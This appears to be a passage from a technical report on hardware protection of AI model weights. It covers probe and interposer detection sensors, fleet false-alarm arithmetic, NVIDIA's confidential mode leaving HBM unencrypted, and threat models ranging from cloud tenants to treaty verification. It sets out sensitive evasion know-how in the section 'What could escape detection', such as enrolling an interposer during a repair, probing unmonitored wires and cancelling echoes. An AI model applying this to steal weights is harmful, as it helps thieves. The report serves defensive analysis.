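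Xu and colleagues built a prototype from an FPGA and a custom circuit board, and tested it on six wires, each 25 cm long, at a clock rate of 156 MHz. They designed a version for a memory bus but didn't build it. The prototype detected all three kinds of tampering they tried:

- Replacing the chip at the far end with another of the same model produced a large echo from that end.
- Soldering on a wire that led to an oscilloscope changed the pattern permanently, so the damage still showed after they removed the wire.
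- Holding a magnetic probe near the wire, without touching it, produced a much smaller change that was still clearly above the noise.

The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms are as common as misses, was below 0.06% at room temperature. It rose to 0.14% when the temperature varied between 23 and 75 °C, and to 0.27% when the researchers shook the board. These rates measure how well the prototype told six wires apart over 8,192 measurements. The paper gives no rate for missed probes, only example traces.

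A check took up to 50 microseconds. In that time, a Rubin GPU at full bandwidth could read nearly 1 GB, so someone who attached a probe to a running machine might capture a little over 1% of the 70 GB model before the alarm. The logic used 71 registers and 124 lookup tables, a tiny part of the FPGA, and several sensors could share most of that logic. The prototype also needed a few components outside the FPGA. *A High-Performance, Reconfigurable, Fully Integrated Time-Domain Reflectometry Architecture Using Digital I/Os* (Xu, Mauldin and colleagues, 2021) describes a later reflectometer built entirely inside an FPGA.

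### Timing shifts on a DDR4 module

The same group tested a simpler sensor on a real memory bus in *Runtime Detection of Probing/Tampering on Interconnecting Buses* (Xu, Mauldin and colleagues, 2021). The sensor measures when the signal leaves the processor instead of recording its echoes. A probe changes the impedance the transmitter drives, so the voltage crosses the threshold between 0 and 1 slightly earlier or later.

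A second circuit beside the transmitter reads the outgoing signal back and passes it through an adjustable delay to a flip-flop. The flip-flop captures a 0 or a 1 at each tick of the clock. At startup, the sensor adjusts the delay until the signal's rising edge arrives at the tick. Because of noise, the flip-flop then captures a 1 about half the time. If a probe shifts the edge, this share moves away from 50% and the sensor raises an alarm. In the experiment, the share went from one extreme to the other over about 3 picoseconds of delay, so even a one-picosecond shift would be obvious. Each reading used 10,000 rising edges, which take at least 8 microseconds at the bus's clock rate of 1.2 GHz.

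The researchers built the sensor into an FPGA's memory controller and monitored the clock wire of a 2 GB DDR4 module running at 2,400 million transfers per second while a memory test ran. The signal shifted when they installed either of two memory interposers, when they placed an ordinary probe at either of two positions, and when they cooled the module with freeze spray, as in a cold-boot attack.

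This is stronger evidence for memory than DIVOT's, because the bus was real and in use. But the paper gives no error rates. The freeze-spray result shows that the sensor responds to sudden cold, so it will also respond to other temperature changes, and the paper doesn't report how much the reading drifts as a server's load varies. The sensor also can't locate the change along the wire.

Xu and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Oksman, that needs less new hardware. The controller deliberately misaligns the data with its timing signal so that some writes fail. An added interposer changes the pattern of failures. The whole system has to stop for each test, so an attacker could still read data between tests.

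### Sensors already in the link, the chip and the board

Before a fast link can carry data reliably, the chips at each end must calibrate it by adjusting settings such as transmitter strength and receiver timing to suit the wires. In *Snoop detection on calibrated bus*, a Lenovo patent, Billau, Gravrok and colleagues (2014) propose measuring these settings in a secure place, at several voltages and temperatures, and storing them permanently. Whenever the machine recalibrates, a watchdog circuit compares the new settings with those stored for similar conditions. This is attractive for accelerators because their memory links need calibration anyway. However, the settings move in steps, and a probe with only a slight electrical effect might not push any of them to the next step. The patent doesn't establish how well the design would work.

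Other sensors protect wires inside a chip, where an attacker's needle may add only 20 femtofarads of capacitance. Moghadas Tabatabaei Zavareh (2024) compares several in *Sensors for Data Bus Protection*. Early ones turned the difference in delay between two wires into a voltage, and later ones checked which wire's signal arrived first. His own design, ROPAD, temporarily turns each wire into an oscillator, which runs more slowly if a probe adds capacitance. If a wire and its circuits have 400 femtofarads, a 20-femtofarad needle slows the oscillator by about 5%, so its counter is at 952 when a clean wire's counter reaches 1,000. In simulation, ROPAD could protect wires with four times the capacitance that earlier designs could handle.

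ROPAD would be a poor choice for detecting a memory interposer. It compares wires with each other and assumes that at least one has no probe, but an interposer under a memory module loads all of them, perhaps almost equally. The bus also has to stop carrying data during the test.

A check of the power distribution network can cover a whole circuit board, because every powered component affects the network's impedance and an added chip changes it. *PDNPulse* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2022) measured this impedance on unpowered boards from 300 kHz to 3 GHz and compared it with that of genuine boards. In most tests, this separated altered or counterfeit boards from genuine ones without error, but the samples were small, with one test using five genuine boards and five with implants.

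PDNPulse's main difficulty was ordinary manufacturing variation. On one type of board, some genuine boards with chips from different weeks differed more from each other than from a board with a recycled chip, so a single threshold misclassified some boards. The researchers recommend building a separate reference for each production batch. An implant that takes its power from a battery or the data wires could also escape the check. In a simulation, when the researchers measured at a single point elsewhere on the board, placing the implant next to the capacitors that smooth the supply reduced accuracy to 52.3% or less, barely better than guessing. Measuring between two points on either side of the implant worked better.

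### Protecting the whole case

A device can instead detect an intruder before they reach the wires. Hardware security modules, which store cryptographic keys, use lid switches, light sensors and fine wire meshes that break if someone drills through them. When the module detects tampering, it erases its keys. Xu and colleagues cite an IBM security processor with a shielded enclosure and an array of sensors, but consider it too expensive for general use.

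Radio could make probe detection affordable for a whole server. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat and colleagues put two antennas inside the case and monitored how signals travelled between them. Over ten days, the system detected thin needles that a robot inserted into a running server.

Fans make probes harder to detect because their blades also disturb the radio signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a desktop computer with a narrow radio band and needles in 250 positions. When the researchers set the alarm threshold with the fan off and then turned the fan on, 83% of the measurements without a needle caused a false alarm. Raising the threshold stopped the false alarms, but the system then missed 77% of the needles. After the researchers added a panel with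 64 adjustable reflectors and tuned it to cancel the fan's effect, the system missed 23% of the needles with no false alarms. Air-cooled AI servers have many powerful fans, so they would probably be a harder test. The system also needs a safe way to resume after technicians open a server for legitimate repairs.

### Inside the accelerator's package

HBM's wires are much harder to reach than those of a memory module, but they are harder to monitor with reflections. *T-TER* gives a rule of thumb that a wire behaves like a transmission line, with distinct echoes, only if the signal's rise time is less than twice the time the signal takes to cross the wire. If an HBM wire is 5 mm long and signals travel along it at the same speed as on a circuit board, an echo from the far end returns after 67 picoseconds, so the rise time would have to be shorter than that. DIVOT's time steps would give only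 six points along such a wire, compared with about 300 on the prototype's 25 cm wires.

Rubin's eight stacks also have many wires to check, with 16,384 data wires assuming the standard 2,048 per stack. If a single DIVOT circuit could connect to each in turn, it would check them all in 0.8 seconds, which is acceptable if a probe stays in place for longer. The 2021 timing sensor may suit HBM better because it doesn't need to separate echoes. Even on a short wire, a probe would add electrical load and shift the signal's edge. Xu and colleagues think their method could work on packaging interposers, but they didn't test it there.

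*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) instead monitors the power network that the dies in a package share. One trusted die contains 32 small blocks, each with a circuit that draws current in rapid pulses and a sensor that measures how the supply voltage responds. The die varies the pulse frequency to record a signature of the surrounding hardware, then compares it with one recorded earlier. This can reveal a malicious circuit even when it is idle, because idle hardware still affects the network's impedance.

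The researchers tested this on an FPGA with three logic dies and HBM in one package. The method detected a small malicious circuit in a neighbouring die and distinguished two designs that used 129 and 133 links across the packaging interposer. They used this difference in links as a stand-in for tampering with the interposer. They made these changes by reconfiguring the FPGA, without probing or cutting any wires or altering the HBM. The experiment shows that the sensor is sensitive to small changes in the package, but not that it would detect a probe on an HBM wire.

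An attacker could probe the back of the processor die instead of the wires. In many modern packages, that side is open to laser and electromagnetic attacks. *BackMon* (Mosavirik and Tajik) uses impedance sensors on the chip to detect tampering there. On most accelerators, the attacker would have to remove the cooling hardware first.

### What could escape detection

No one appears to have published a test of any of these sensors on an AI accelerator or against the interposers of 2025 and 2026. The closest is a 2021 test with two interposers on DDR4. An interposer adds a connector and some wire, so it should be easier to detect than a light probe. One extra centimetre of wire delays an echo from the memory by 0.13 nanoseconds, about 12 of DIVOT's time steps. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM interposer can leave signals unchanged to avoid detection, but its circuit board is still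 on the bus. DDRop's interposer doesn't slow the bus, but it also adds wire. These are good reasons to expect the sensors to work, but attackers haven't yet had to design an interposer to evade them.

**A device present at enrolment** becomes part of the fingerprint, so the sensor would raise an alarm only if someone removed the device. Enrolling at the factory helps if the memory is already in place and the attacker doesn't work there. Comparing the board with others, as in PDNPulse, could catch some devices before enrolment. The 2021 sensor has a related weakness because it adjusts its delay at startup. If someone attached a probe while the machine was off, the sensor would treat the altered timing as normal unless it compared the new delay with a stored one.

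**A swapped memory module** should be easy to detect, since DIVOT detected a replacement chip of the same model. But operators routinely replace faulty modules, and each replacement requires a new enrolment, during which a dishonest technician could enrol an interposer together with the new module. The machine's owner could require a signed approval and a second person for each enrolment, which would make this harder but add work to every repair. DIVOT can also stop a stolen module from working in another machine, but only if the memory manufacturer builds a sensor into the module.

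**Temperature and ageing** change both the wires and the sensor. Heating a circuit board changes its impedance fairly evenly, so the pattern changes less than the absolute values. Moghadas Tabatabaei Zavareh warns that ageing transistors change delays on a chip, which matters most when the sensor has to detect very light probes. A sensor could update its reference gradually to allow for ageing, but it should limit the total change from the original enrolment, or a patient attacker might make many small alterations without being detected.

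A probe that barely loads the wire may produce an echo too weak to measure. The probe in the 2021 test had a resistance of 100,000 ohms, which by itself would reflect 0.025% of the signal, but its capacitance of 0.6 picofarads reflects about 11% at 1.2 GHz. A needle with a capacitance of 0.02 picofarads would reflect roughly 0.4%, nearly 30 times less. Averaging reduces random noise in proportion to the square root of the number of measurements, so detecting the needle equally well would take about 900 times as many. DIVOT would then need 45 milliseconds instead of 50 microseconds, which is still far less time than it takes to attach a probe. Averaging doesn't remove slow drift, though, so drift probably limits how weak an echo can be detected.

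An attacker can evade detection more simply by **probing an unmonitored wire**. The 2021 sensor and DIVOT's memory design both monitor only the clock wire. An interposer for a whole module has to carry the clock, but a probe on a single data wire may leave the clock almost unchanged.

Contactless sensing is detectable only at close range. The magnetic probe that DIVOT detected was close enough to disturb the field around the wire. An antenna several metres away, like the one used to recover a network's architecture from a GPU's radio emissions, would have no measurable effect on the wires.

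**Cancelling the echo** is a more sophisticated attack. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues simulated it against their radio system by adding a signal that cancelled the needle's effect. The attack worked well when the attacker knew the reflectors' settings, but much less well when the settings were random. An attacker with an active interposer might try something similar on a memory bus. DIVOT has no comparable secret settings, because its measurements follow the signals already on the wire.

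### False alarms across 100,000 accelerators

A low error rate can still cause an unmanageable number of alarms. Suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators, each with one monitored wire, and uses DIVOT's equal error rates as the chance of a false alarm per check:

| Checks on each accelerator | False alarms per day at 0.06% | False alarms per day at 0.27% |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 60 | 270 |
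| Once an hour | 1,440 | 6,480 |
| Every 50 microseconds | 104 billion | 467 billion |

Continuous monitoring is therefore impossible if every failed check raises an alarm. Suppose instead that the sensor groups its checks into fives and raises an alarm only if all five in a group fail. If the errors are independent, the rate for the whole fleet is

$$10^5 \times \frac{1.73\times10^{9}}{5} \times 0.0006^5 \approx 0.003 \text{ per day}$$

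where $1.73\times10^{9}$ is the number of checks per accelerator per day. That is about one false alarm a year. At an error rate of 0.27%, the same calculation gives five a day. The sensor would still detect an attached probe within a fraction of a millisecond if single checks rarely missed it.

The weak point is the assumption that the five checks are independent. Electrical noise changes from one check to the next, but a hot wire stays hot for minutes, so all five can fail for the same reason. A cooling fault could set off hundreds of sensors at once. The operator could recognise such a fault from the number of neighbouring machines affected, but a slightly loose connector in one server would look much more like an attack.

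Real probes are presumably rare, which makes each alarm less informative. If $D$ is the number of real probes detected per year, $N$ the number of accelerators and $f$ the yearly rate of false alarms on each one, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{D}{D + Nf}$$

Suppose a fleet of 100,000 accelerators is probed ten times a year and the sensors detect every probe. If each accelerator has one false alarm every ten years, the fleet has 10,000 false alarms a year, or about 27 a day, and only about one alarm in a thousand is real. For half the alarms to be real, each accelerator could have only one false alarm every 10,000 years.

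At 27 alarms a day, an operator could respond to each one by moving the work to another machine and sending a technician to look. But technicians who find nothing a thousand times in a row may stop looking carefully. Automatically erasing the keys would stop a real theft sooner, but each false alarm would interrupt a customer's work.

Small experiments can't show that a sensor is reliable enough. To establish with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once per 10,000 years of operation, an operator would need about 30,000 accelerator-years without a false alarm. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators could provide that in less than four months, but the longest test described here covered one server for ten days.

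## Commercial accelerators and the trust placed in memory inside the package

The probe sensors and tag schemes described so far are mostly research designs, but customers can already rent GPUs with a confidential mode. NVIDIA's mode is the best documented. Its GPUs authenticate and decrypt data on arrival, then store it in HBM as plaintext because NVIDIA assumes attackers can't reach the wires inside the package.

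### From the model file to HBM

NVIDIA introduced this mode with its Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and extended it to the Blackwell and Rubin generations. On Hopper and Blackwell, it requires a server processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The weights typically reach the GPU as follows:

1. The owner sends the encrypted model to the server. In NVIDIA's design for containers, a key server releases the decryption key only after attestation succeeds.
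2. Software in the virtual machine decrypts the model. NVIDIA's driver encrypts it again under a key shared with the GPU and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, an area of server memory that the GPU may read.
3. The GPU copies the ciphertext over PCIe, checks its tag and decrypts it.
4. The GPU writes the plaintext to a protected region of HBM, where a hardware firewall keeps the host from reading it.

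The transfer uses AES-GCM, which combines counter-mode encryption with an authentication tag. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the receiver relies on its own count of messages, so a replayed message fails authentication. If an attacker drops a message, the two counts no longer agree and the next message fails, so the attack that DDRop used on memory modules would cause an error here.

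The driver also encrypts and signs the GPU's commands and programs. Gu and colleagues found that some bookkeeping data for those commands, such as the read and write positions in a queue, is still sent in plaintext.

NVIDIA measured transfer speeds of about 4 GB per second on H100 systems, where encryption on the server's processor limits them. At that speed, loading the 70 GB model from the earlier example would take about 17 seconds. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt data on the PCIe link if the processor supports it, which removes the bounce buffer and the extra copying.

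Once the weights are in HBM, they depend on access control for protection. According to NVIDIA's first white paper on confidential mode, a reset locks the GPU's memory until firmware has erased it, to prevent cold-boot attacks. The firmware also sets up the firewall before the GPU accepts any work. Confidential mode disables the debugging port and the performance counters. *DeepSniffer* used the same kind of counters to infer a network's structure.

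### Between GPUs

Large models run on several GPUs, which exchange activations over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between chips. NVLink's wires leave the package, so the argument for trusting HBM doesn't apply to them. Even so, Hopper's eight-GPU confidential mode sends NVLink traffic unencrypted. NVIDIA says it removed the encryption to improve performance.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. Rubin extends this to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 Vera processors. NVIDIA also lists encryption for NVLink-C2C, the link between each Vera processor and its GPUs.

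| Product in confidential mode | Link to the processor | Links between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one GPU | Encrypted and authenticated | Not used | HBM; NVIDIA states that it is unencrypted |
| H100 or H200, eight GPUs | Encrypted and authenticated | Plaintext | HBM; unencrypted |
| B200 or B300, up to eight GPUs | Encrypted and authenticated | Encrypted | HBM; no encryption specified |
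| Vera Rubin rack, 72 GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | HBM4; no encryption specified |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, one GPU | Encrypted and authenticated | Not used | GDDR7 on the board; no encryption specified |

### Does any generation encrypt HBM?

NVIDIA says the H100's HBM is not encrypted and is "considered secure against everyday physical attack tools." According to NVIDIA, this lack of encryption is why memory bandwidth is the same with confidential mode on or off.

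Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption on the paths into and out of the Blackwell GPU but none for HBM. Jain and colleagues state that both Hopper and Blackwell control access to HBM without encrypting its contents. Nertney and Mandakolathur do mention keys for encrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but the same phrase appears in the white paper for the H100, a Hopper GPU, so it isn't evidence of HBM encryption.

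NVIDIA hasn't ruled out HBM encryption for Rubin as plainly as it did for the H100. But the security technologies it lists for the rack all protect links or devices' connections to them, not HBM, and NVIDIA would probably advertise HBM encryption if it had added it.

None of these documents describes tags or an integrity tree for HBM either. Unchanged bandwidth doesn't rule out tags, since Intel stores its tags in spare error-correction bits, which takes no extra bandwidth. But without a stated mechanism, a customer shouldn't assume that the GPU authenticates what it reads from HBM.

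### "Every bus"

NVIDIA claims much broader encryption in its publicity than in its specifications. In January 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of the Rubin rack that "every single bus is now encrypted", then named PCIe and the NVLink connections, according to Rev's transcript, *NVIDIA at CES 2026*. VentureBeat also reported that the rack "encrypts every bus".

The connection between a GPU and its HBM is also a bus, and it has by far the most bandwidth. NVLink, NVLink-C2C and PCIe together have a peak bandwidth of about 5.7 TB/s per GPU, based on the link speeds in NVIDIA's description of Rubin. HBM has a peak of 19.2 TB/s, a specification NVIDIA lowered in September 2026 from the 22 TB/s in that description. Huang's claim is accurate for the links he named, but more than three-quarters of the GPU's peak external bandwidth is on the HBM bus, for which NVIDIA specifies no encryption.

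Other phrases are easy to misread in the same way. NVIDIA writes on its product page that confidential computing "encrypts and protects data during execution", although the H100 stores data in memory and computes on it in plaintext. The cloud company Spheron tells customers that Hopper has encryption circuits in its HBM subsystem, which contradicts NVIDIA's account.

The product page also advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance. When NVIDIA ran a 397-billion-weight model on B300 GPUs, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the number of users and the length of the text. NVIDIA attributes the loss mainly to launching work on the GPU and to transfers from the processor. These results therefore don't measure how much memory encryption would reduce throughput.

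### A threat model with a gap in the middle

Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" in the threat model and exclude "sophisticated" ones. One of their stated goals is to stop interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data or code. NVIDIA uses its own encryption toward that goal on PCIe, but it relies on Intel and AMD to protect the server's DDR memory, and both companies exclude physical attacks on that memory.

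WireTap and TEE.fail then used that kind of interposer to read secrets. NVIDIA had included the attack in its threat model, but protection against it depended on other companies, which had never promised to provide it. A customer who reads only the GPU's threat model would not learn that this promise was missing.

### The case for leaving HBM unprotected

Yang and Jog trace trust in HBM back to Graviton, a 2018 research design for confidential computing on GPUs. Its designers assumed that memory in the package would be extremely hard to read or alter. Many later papers adopted this assumption, but its wide acceptance doesn't show that anyone has tested it.

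The argument for trusting memory inside the package has four premises: HBM's wires are inside the package, probing them is expensive and destructive, nobody has shown a disturbance attack on deployed parts, and encryption would add too much overhead.

The wires between the GPU and its HBM are inside the package. This rules out the interposers used against servers, which plug in between a memory module and its slot, but only for data that stay in HBM. Rubin GPUs can move parts of the KV cache to the Vera processor's LPDDR memory, which is on removable modules. Huang also described a further store on the rack's network, with 16 TB for each GPU.

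Trusting memory inside the package also means assuming that nobody tampered with the package or its parts before it left the factory. A memory manufacturer supplies the HBM stack and its base die, and another company may assemble the package. Someone who altered a part during manufacture or assembly wouldn't need to open the package later.

**Probing is costly and destructive.** Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the package to probe HBM, because its dense wiring and protective layers make permanent damage likely. Their reasoning is plausible, but they give no cost or failure rate. TEE.fail showed that the cost of reading a memory bus can fall a long way, but HBM has no connector to exploit, so the cost of probing it is unlikely to fall as quickly.

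The number of wires is a bigger obstacle than the risk of damage. If a Rubin GPU spreads a 70 GB model evenly over its 256 memory channels, each 64-bit channel carries about 273 MB of it. To get the whole model, an attacker would have to tap thousands of wires or tap the channels one at a time. The TEE.fail researchers got around a similar limit by controlling the operating system. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, however, the driver that places the data runs inside the customer's virtual machine, where the operator shouldn't be able to control it.

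Destroying chips matters less to an attacker who has many of them. Suppose a laboratory has a 5% chance of attaching its probes and leaving the GPU in working order. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

which passes one half at the fourteenth attempt. An operator who hosts a valuable model on thousands of GPUs could afford to lose 13. The 5% is only an illustration, and the real figure may be far lower, but a high failure rate protects a model only if the attacker can't keep trying.

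Yang and Jog are right that nobody has publicly shown a Rowhammer attack on a server GPU with HBM, but the tests that found no bit flips covered only a few cards and methods.

This premise is about altered data, which encryption alone wouldn't detect. It therefore supports leaving out tags but is irrelevant to encryption.

Encrypting HBM with AES-XTS needs no extra bandwidth, although it does need circuits and power, and it delays each read slightly. Jain and colleagues write that encrypting HBM would add prohibitive overhead to every access, but they don't measure that overhead.

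Encrypting memory traffic on a Blackwell GPU with about 8 TB/s of bandwidth would take roughly 80 watts, based on the figure given earlier for a fast AES circuit of 165 picojoules for every 16 bytes. NVIDIA ran its B300 tests with a limit of 1,100 watts per GPU, so encryption would use about 7% of that. This is a substantial power demand for a chip designer to accommodate, though hardly prohibitive, and a newer manufacturing process would reduce it.

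NVIDIA's encryption of NVLink gives another reason to doubt the premise. Rubin encrypts NVLink at up to 3.6 TB/s, and HBM is currently only about five times as fast, at 19.2 TB/s. NVIDIA also removed NVLink encryption from Hopper's eight-GPU mode to improve performance, but accepted the overhead and included encryption in the next generation.

Tags use less than 1% of bandwidth with large blocks, but their actual overhead on HBM4 is unknown. Full protection with an integrity tree would probably add high overhead, but nobody seems to have shown that encryption or tags on the weights would.

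Together, the premises give good reason to think that memory inside the package is safe from an intruder who has an hour with a server and some second-hand equipment, but much weaker reason to think it is safe from an organisation with a laboratory, spare GPUs and plenty of time.

Encrypting HBM would mainly help against someone probing the wires, and even they would still see repeated ciphertexts if the designers chose AES-XTS. If the GPU's firewall failed and let a hostile request reach the memory controller, the controller would probably decrypt the data as usual. Detecting changes would also require tags.

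### Memory outside the package

NVIDIA supports confidential mode on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, according to its release notes. The card's GDDR7 chips are soldered to the board around the GPU, so the wires between processor and memory cross the circuit board. The main premise of the argument for trusting HBM, that these wires stay inside the package, is therefore false for this card.

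The published threat model covers interposers on "DDR memory" but doesn't mention GDDR. If the card leaves its memory in plaintext, as the H100 does, a probe on the board could read the weights. Soldered chips and very fast signals would make this harder than attaching an interposer to a server module, but the attacker wouldn't need to open a package. A model's owner should ask NVIDIA to state in writing whether the card encrypts its memory before relying on it to protect the weights from someone with physical access.

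NVIDIA says that its Vera processor supports confidential computing, which its predecessor Grace did not, and that Vera and the GPU can treat LPDDR and HBM as a single pool. The link between the processor and the GPU is encrypted, but NVIDIA does not list any protection for the LPDDR modules themselves. Even if Vera encrypts them, the attacks on Intel and AMD servers show that the customer also needs to know whether ciphertexts repeat and whether the processor detects old data put back in memory.

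There is less public information about other companies' accelerators. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts a server processor's memory, but it doesn't protect data once a virtual machine sends it to a separate accelerator, which needs an encrypted link and its own protection. VentureBeat's comparison of NVIDIA's rack with AMD's Helios rack is too general to establish how AMD protects the HBM in Helios.

*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the accelerator, and that Anthropic runs its models on TPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a model deployed this widely is only as well protected as the weakest of those systems. Better HBM protection on one vendor's chip would not protect the copies on the others.

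### What can still raise an alarm

A customer using NVIDIA's confidential mode has three main sources of evidence: the authenticated links, the GPU's error reports and attestation.

The links detect changes to data in transit. When a tag doesn't match, decryption fails and the GPU or driver reports an error. These checks cover the weights only while they load, which takes seconds. After that, a Rubin GPU can read all 70 GB of weights from HBM about 270 times per second, at 19.2 TB/s. None of those reads has a cryptographic check.

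Error-correcting codes protect reads from HBM only against accidental errors and clumsy tampering. Rubin also has a circuit that tests the GPU's health when it is idle, and NVIDIA's management software monitors the rack for early signs of failure. NVIDIA designed both to find failing hardware and doesn't present them as tamper detection, though they might detect a badly attached probe that caused errors. Customers would be wise to read the error counts from inside their own virtual machine, because the operator could alter any copy that passes through its management system.

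### What attestation proves

During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a private key into each GPU, and outside software can't read it. The GPU uses a key derived from it to sign a report of the form

$$\text{report} = \mathrm{Sign}_{k}(r, m_1, m_2, \ldots, m_n)$$

Here $r$ is a random number from the customer, which stops anyone from reusing an old report. Each $m_i$ is a measurement, usually a hash of firmware or settings. The customer, or a service run by NVIDIA, checks the signature, confirms that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the certificate and compares the measurements with published reference values.

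A valid attestation report shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running authentic firmware in the expected mode, which is roughly how NVIDIA describes the report's purpose. A separate report from the server's processor covers the virtual machine. TEE.fail showed that if an attacker forges the processor's report, a genuine GPU report provides no assurance.

Some measurements depend on how the memory is configured, so attestation can reveal a change in configuration. For example, NVIDIA can permanently switch off a faulty HBM channel on certain Hopper GPUs, and it warned customers that this repair changes the measurements and may cause attestation to fail under some driver versions. But attestation can't reveal a change in the memory's contents, because the weights aren't among the $m_i$. Two GPUs with the same firmware and settings produce the same measurements even if one holds a corrupted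 model.

The customer releases the model's key only after attestation succeeds, so the weights aren't yet in HBM when the GPU signs its startup report, and the report can't include a measurement of them. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, although its release notes recommend repeating it regularly. A repeated report can reveal changes to the firmware or settings, but it still contains no measurement of the weights.

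Including all of HBM in the report wouldn't solve the problem either. Reading 288 GB at 19.2 TB/s takes only 15 milliseconds, but the activations and KV cache have no reference values to compare with.

The report also can't show that the package is intact. If someone opened a GPU and attached a probe without damaging its key or changing its configuration, the chip would still sign valid reports. The signature shows that the right key is present, and the customer has to infer that nobody has altered the hardware around it.

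Attestation can still help check the weights indirectly. If the virtual machine's measured software includes a program that hashes the weights in GPU memory at regular intervals, attestation gives the customer evidence that the program was present at startup. Each matching hash is then evidence that the weights were intact at that moment. But an attacker who can write to HBM may also be able to change the hashing code without invalidating the startup report.

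## How the assumed attacker changes from one setting to another

NVIDIA's confidential mode is designed for a customer who trusts the chipmaker but not the server's operator. Other people face different attackers, and a check that is essential for one of them can be useless for another. Which checks matter usually depends on who owns the hardware and the model, who has physical access to the board, what the attacker wants, and who receives the alarm.

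| Setting | Owner of the hardware | Owner of the model | Who can touch the board | What the attacker wants | Who should receive the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device sold with a secret model inside | The buyer | The seller | The buyer, with no time limit | A copy of the model | A circuit in the device that can act alone |
| Rented cloud accelerator | The cloud company | The tenant | The cloud company's staff | The tenant's weights or prompts | The tenant |
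| GPU shared with strangers | The cloud company | Each tenant | No tenant | Another tenant's data, or control of the machine | The cloud company |
| AI company's own data centre | The company | The company | Technicians, contractors and suppliers | A copy of the weights, or sabotage | Security staff who don't maintain the machines |
| Data centre under a treaty | The operator | The operator | The operator, perhaps with a government's help | A false record of what the machines computed | The treaty partner |

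### When the suspect reads the alarm

Someone who buys a camera or a car with a secret model inside can open it at home. Warning the owner doesn't help because the owner is the suspect, and a warning to the seller won't arrive if the owner disconnects the network. The device therefore has to respond by itself, for instance by erasing the key that decrypts the model. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on verifying how people use AI chips, suggest a battery to keep tamper sensors running when someone cuts the power. The seller can't make the sensors very sensitive, because a false alarm would ruin a customer's product.

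Such a device also needs encrypted memory, because tamper detection can't catch a passive probe that reads data without changing it. General Dynamics' *Helios Memory Guard* (2026), a data sheet for a circuit that encrypts and authenticates external memory, lists no slowdown until the memory bus nears saturation, where throughput falls by about 34%. Decode can come close to saturating the bus, so the seller should plan for a loss of about 34%.

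For a cloud tenant, the suspected attacker is the operator, who owns both the machine and the alarm system. AMD points out that without attestation, an attacker could run the workload unencrypted while claiming otherwise, or replace it with another program. The operator could also suppress an alarm, so a wire sensor that reports only to the operator's management software protects the tenant from a dishonest technician but not from the company itself.

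A chip designer could fix this by including the sensor's reading in the signed attestation report. The operator could then withhold the report but not edit it, and the tenant should treat a missing report as an alarm. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar scheme in which each accelerator frequently sends an "all OK" signal and someone investigates any accelerator that stops sending it.

When customers share a GPU, the assumed attacker is another customer, so the operator is usually the right person to warn. That customer can't attach a probe, so a wire sensor doesn't help, but the count of corrected memory errors can reveal Rowhammer. Gu and colleagues list other threats between tenants, including weak isolation between GPU partitions, code injection and attacks that observe a shared cache. Memory checks can't detect an attacker who only observes the cache, because this causes no wrong reads,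 so renting a whole GPU is a better defence against that attack.

An AI company that owns both the model and the machines can keep a clean copy of the weights, log whatever it likes and dismantle a few GPUs to look for implants. But the person who responds to an alarm may be the one who attached a probe to the machine, so the company should send alarms to people who don't repair machines or enrol new sensors.

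A foreign government might alter a part before the company receives it. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021) describes an attack on packages that combine several dies, in which a malicious die monitors the messages that keep the other dies' caches consistent to reveal which addresses they write. The attack adds no wire that a sensor could detect. An accelerator may not send such messages to its HBM, so this attack may not carry over, but it shows that a die inside the package can be the probe.

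### Stealing from one machine, cheating on thousands

Petrie and Aarne observe that a thief may need to compromise only one accelerator to steal a model, while someone evading limits on computing may have to modify thousands. This changes how good a sensor has to be. Suppose a sensor has a 1% chance of noticing that someone has tampered with an accelerator. A thief who tampers with one escapes 99% of the time. An operator who tampers with 1,000 of them escapes all the sensors with probability

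$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.004\%$$

if the sensors fail independently. A flaw that the operator has found in every sensor would break that assumption.

A government that cheats on a treaty also has to avoid being caught even once, at least while it wants the treaty to continue. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verifying agreements between rival states, calls this a covert adversary and argues that it is far cheaper to defend against than an attacker who can try openly and repeatedly. A seal that reveals tampering may be enough against a covert adversary. Petrie and Aarne add that such a seal isn't enough if the hardware is supposed to enforce the treaty. A government that breaks the treaty openly doesn't mind leaving broken seals, so the accelerator would have to disable itself before anyone could remove the checks.

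### When the owner is both suspect and victim

Suppose two governments agree to limit the training of large models, and one of them, the verifier, wants to know what the other's data centre is computing. The data centre's operator, the prover, controls the software and can open every machine.

Memory authentication doesn't help the verifier here. If the prover trained a forbidden model and reported that the machines were serving a chatbot, the memory would still pass the check, because only the report would be false. Protection from outsiders can even hinder verification. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks other companies' devices from reading GPU memory directly. Tenants want that protection, but an inspector might need to use such a device to read the memory.

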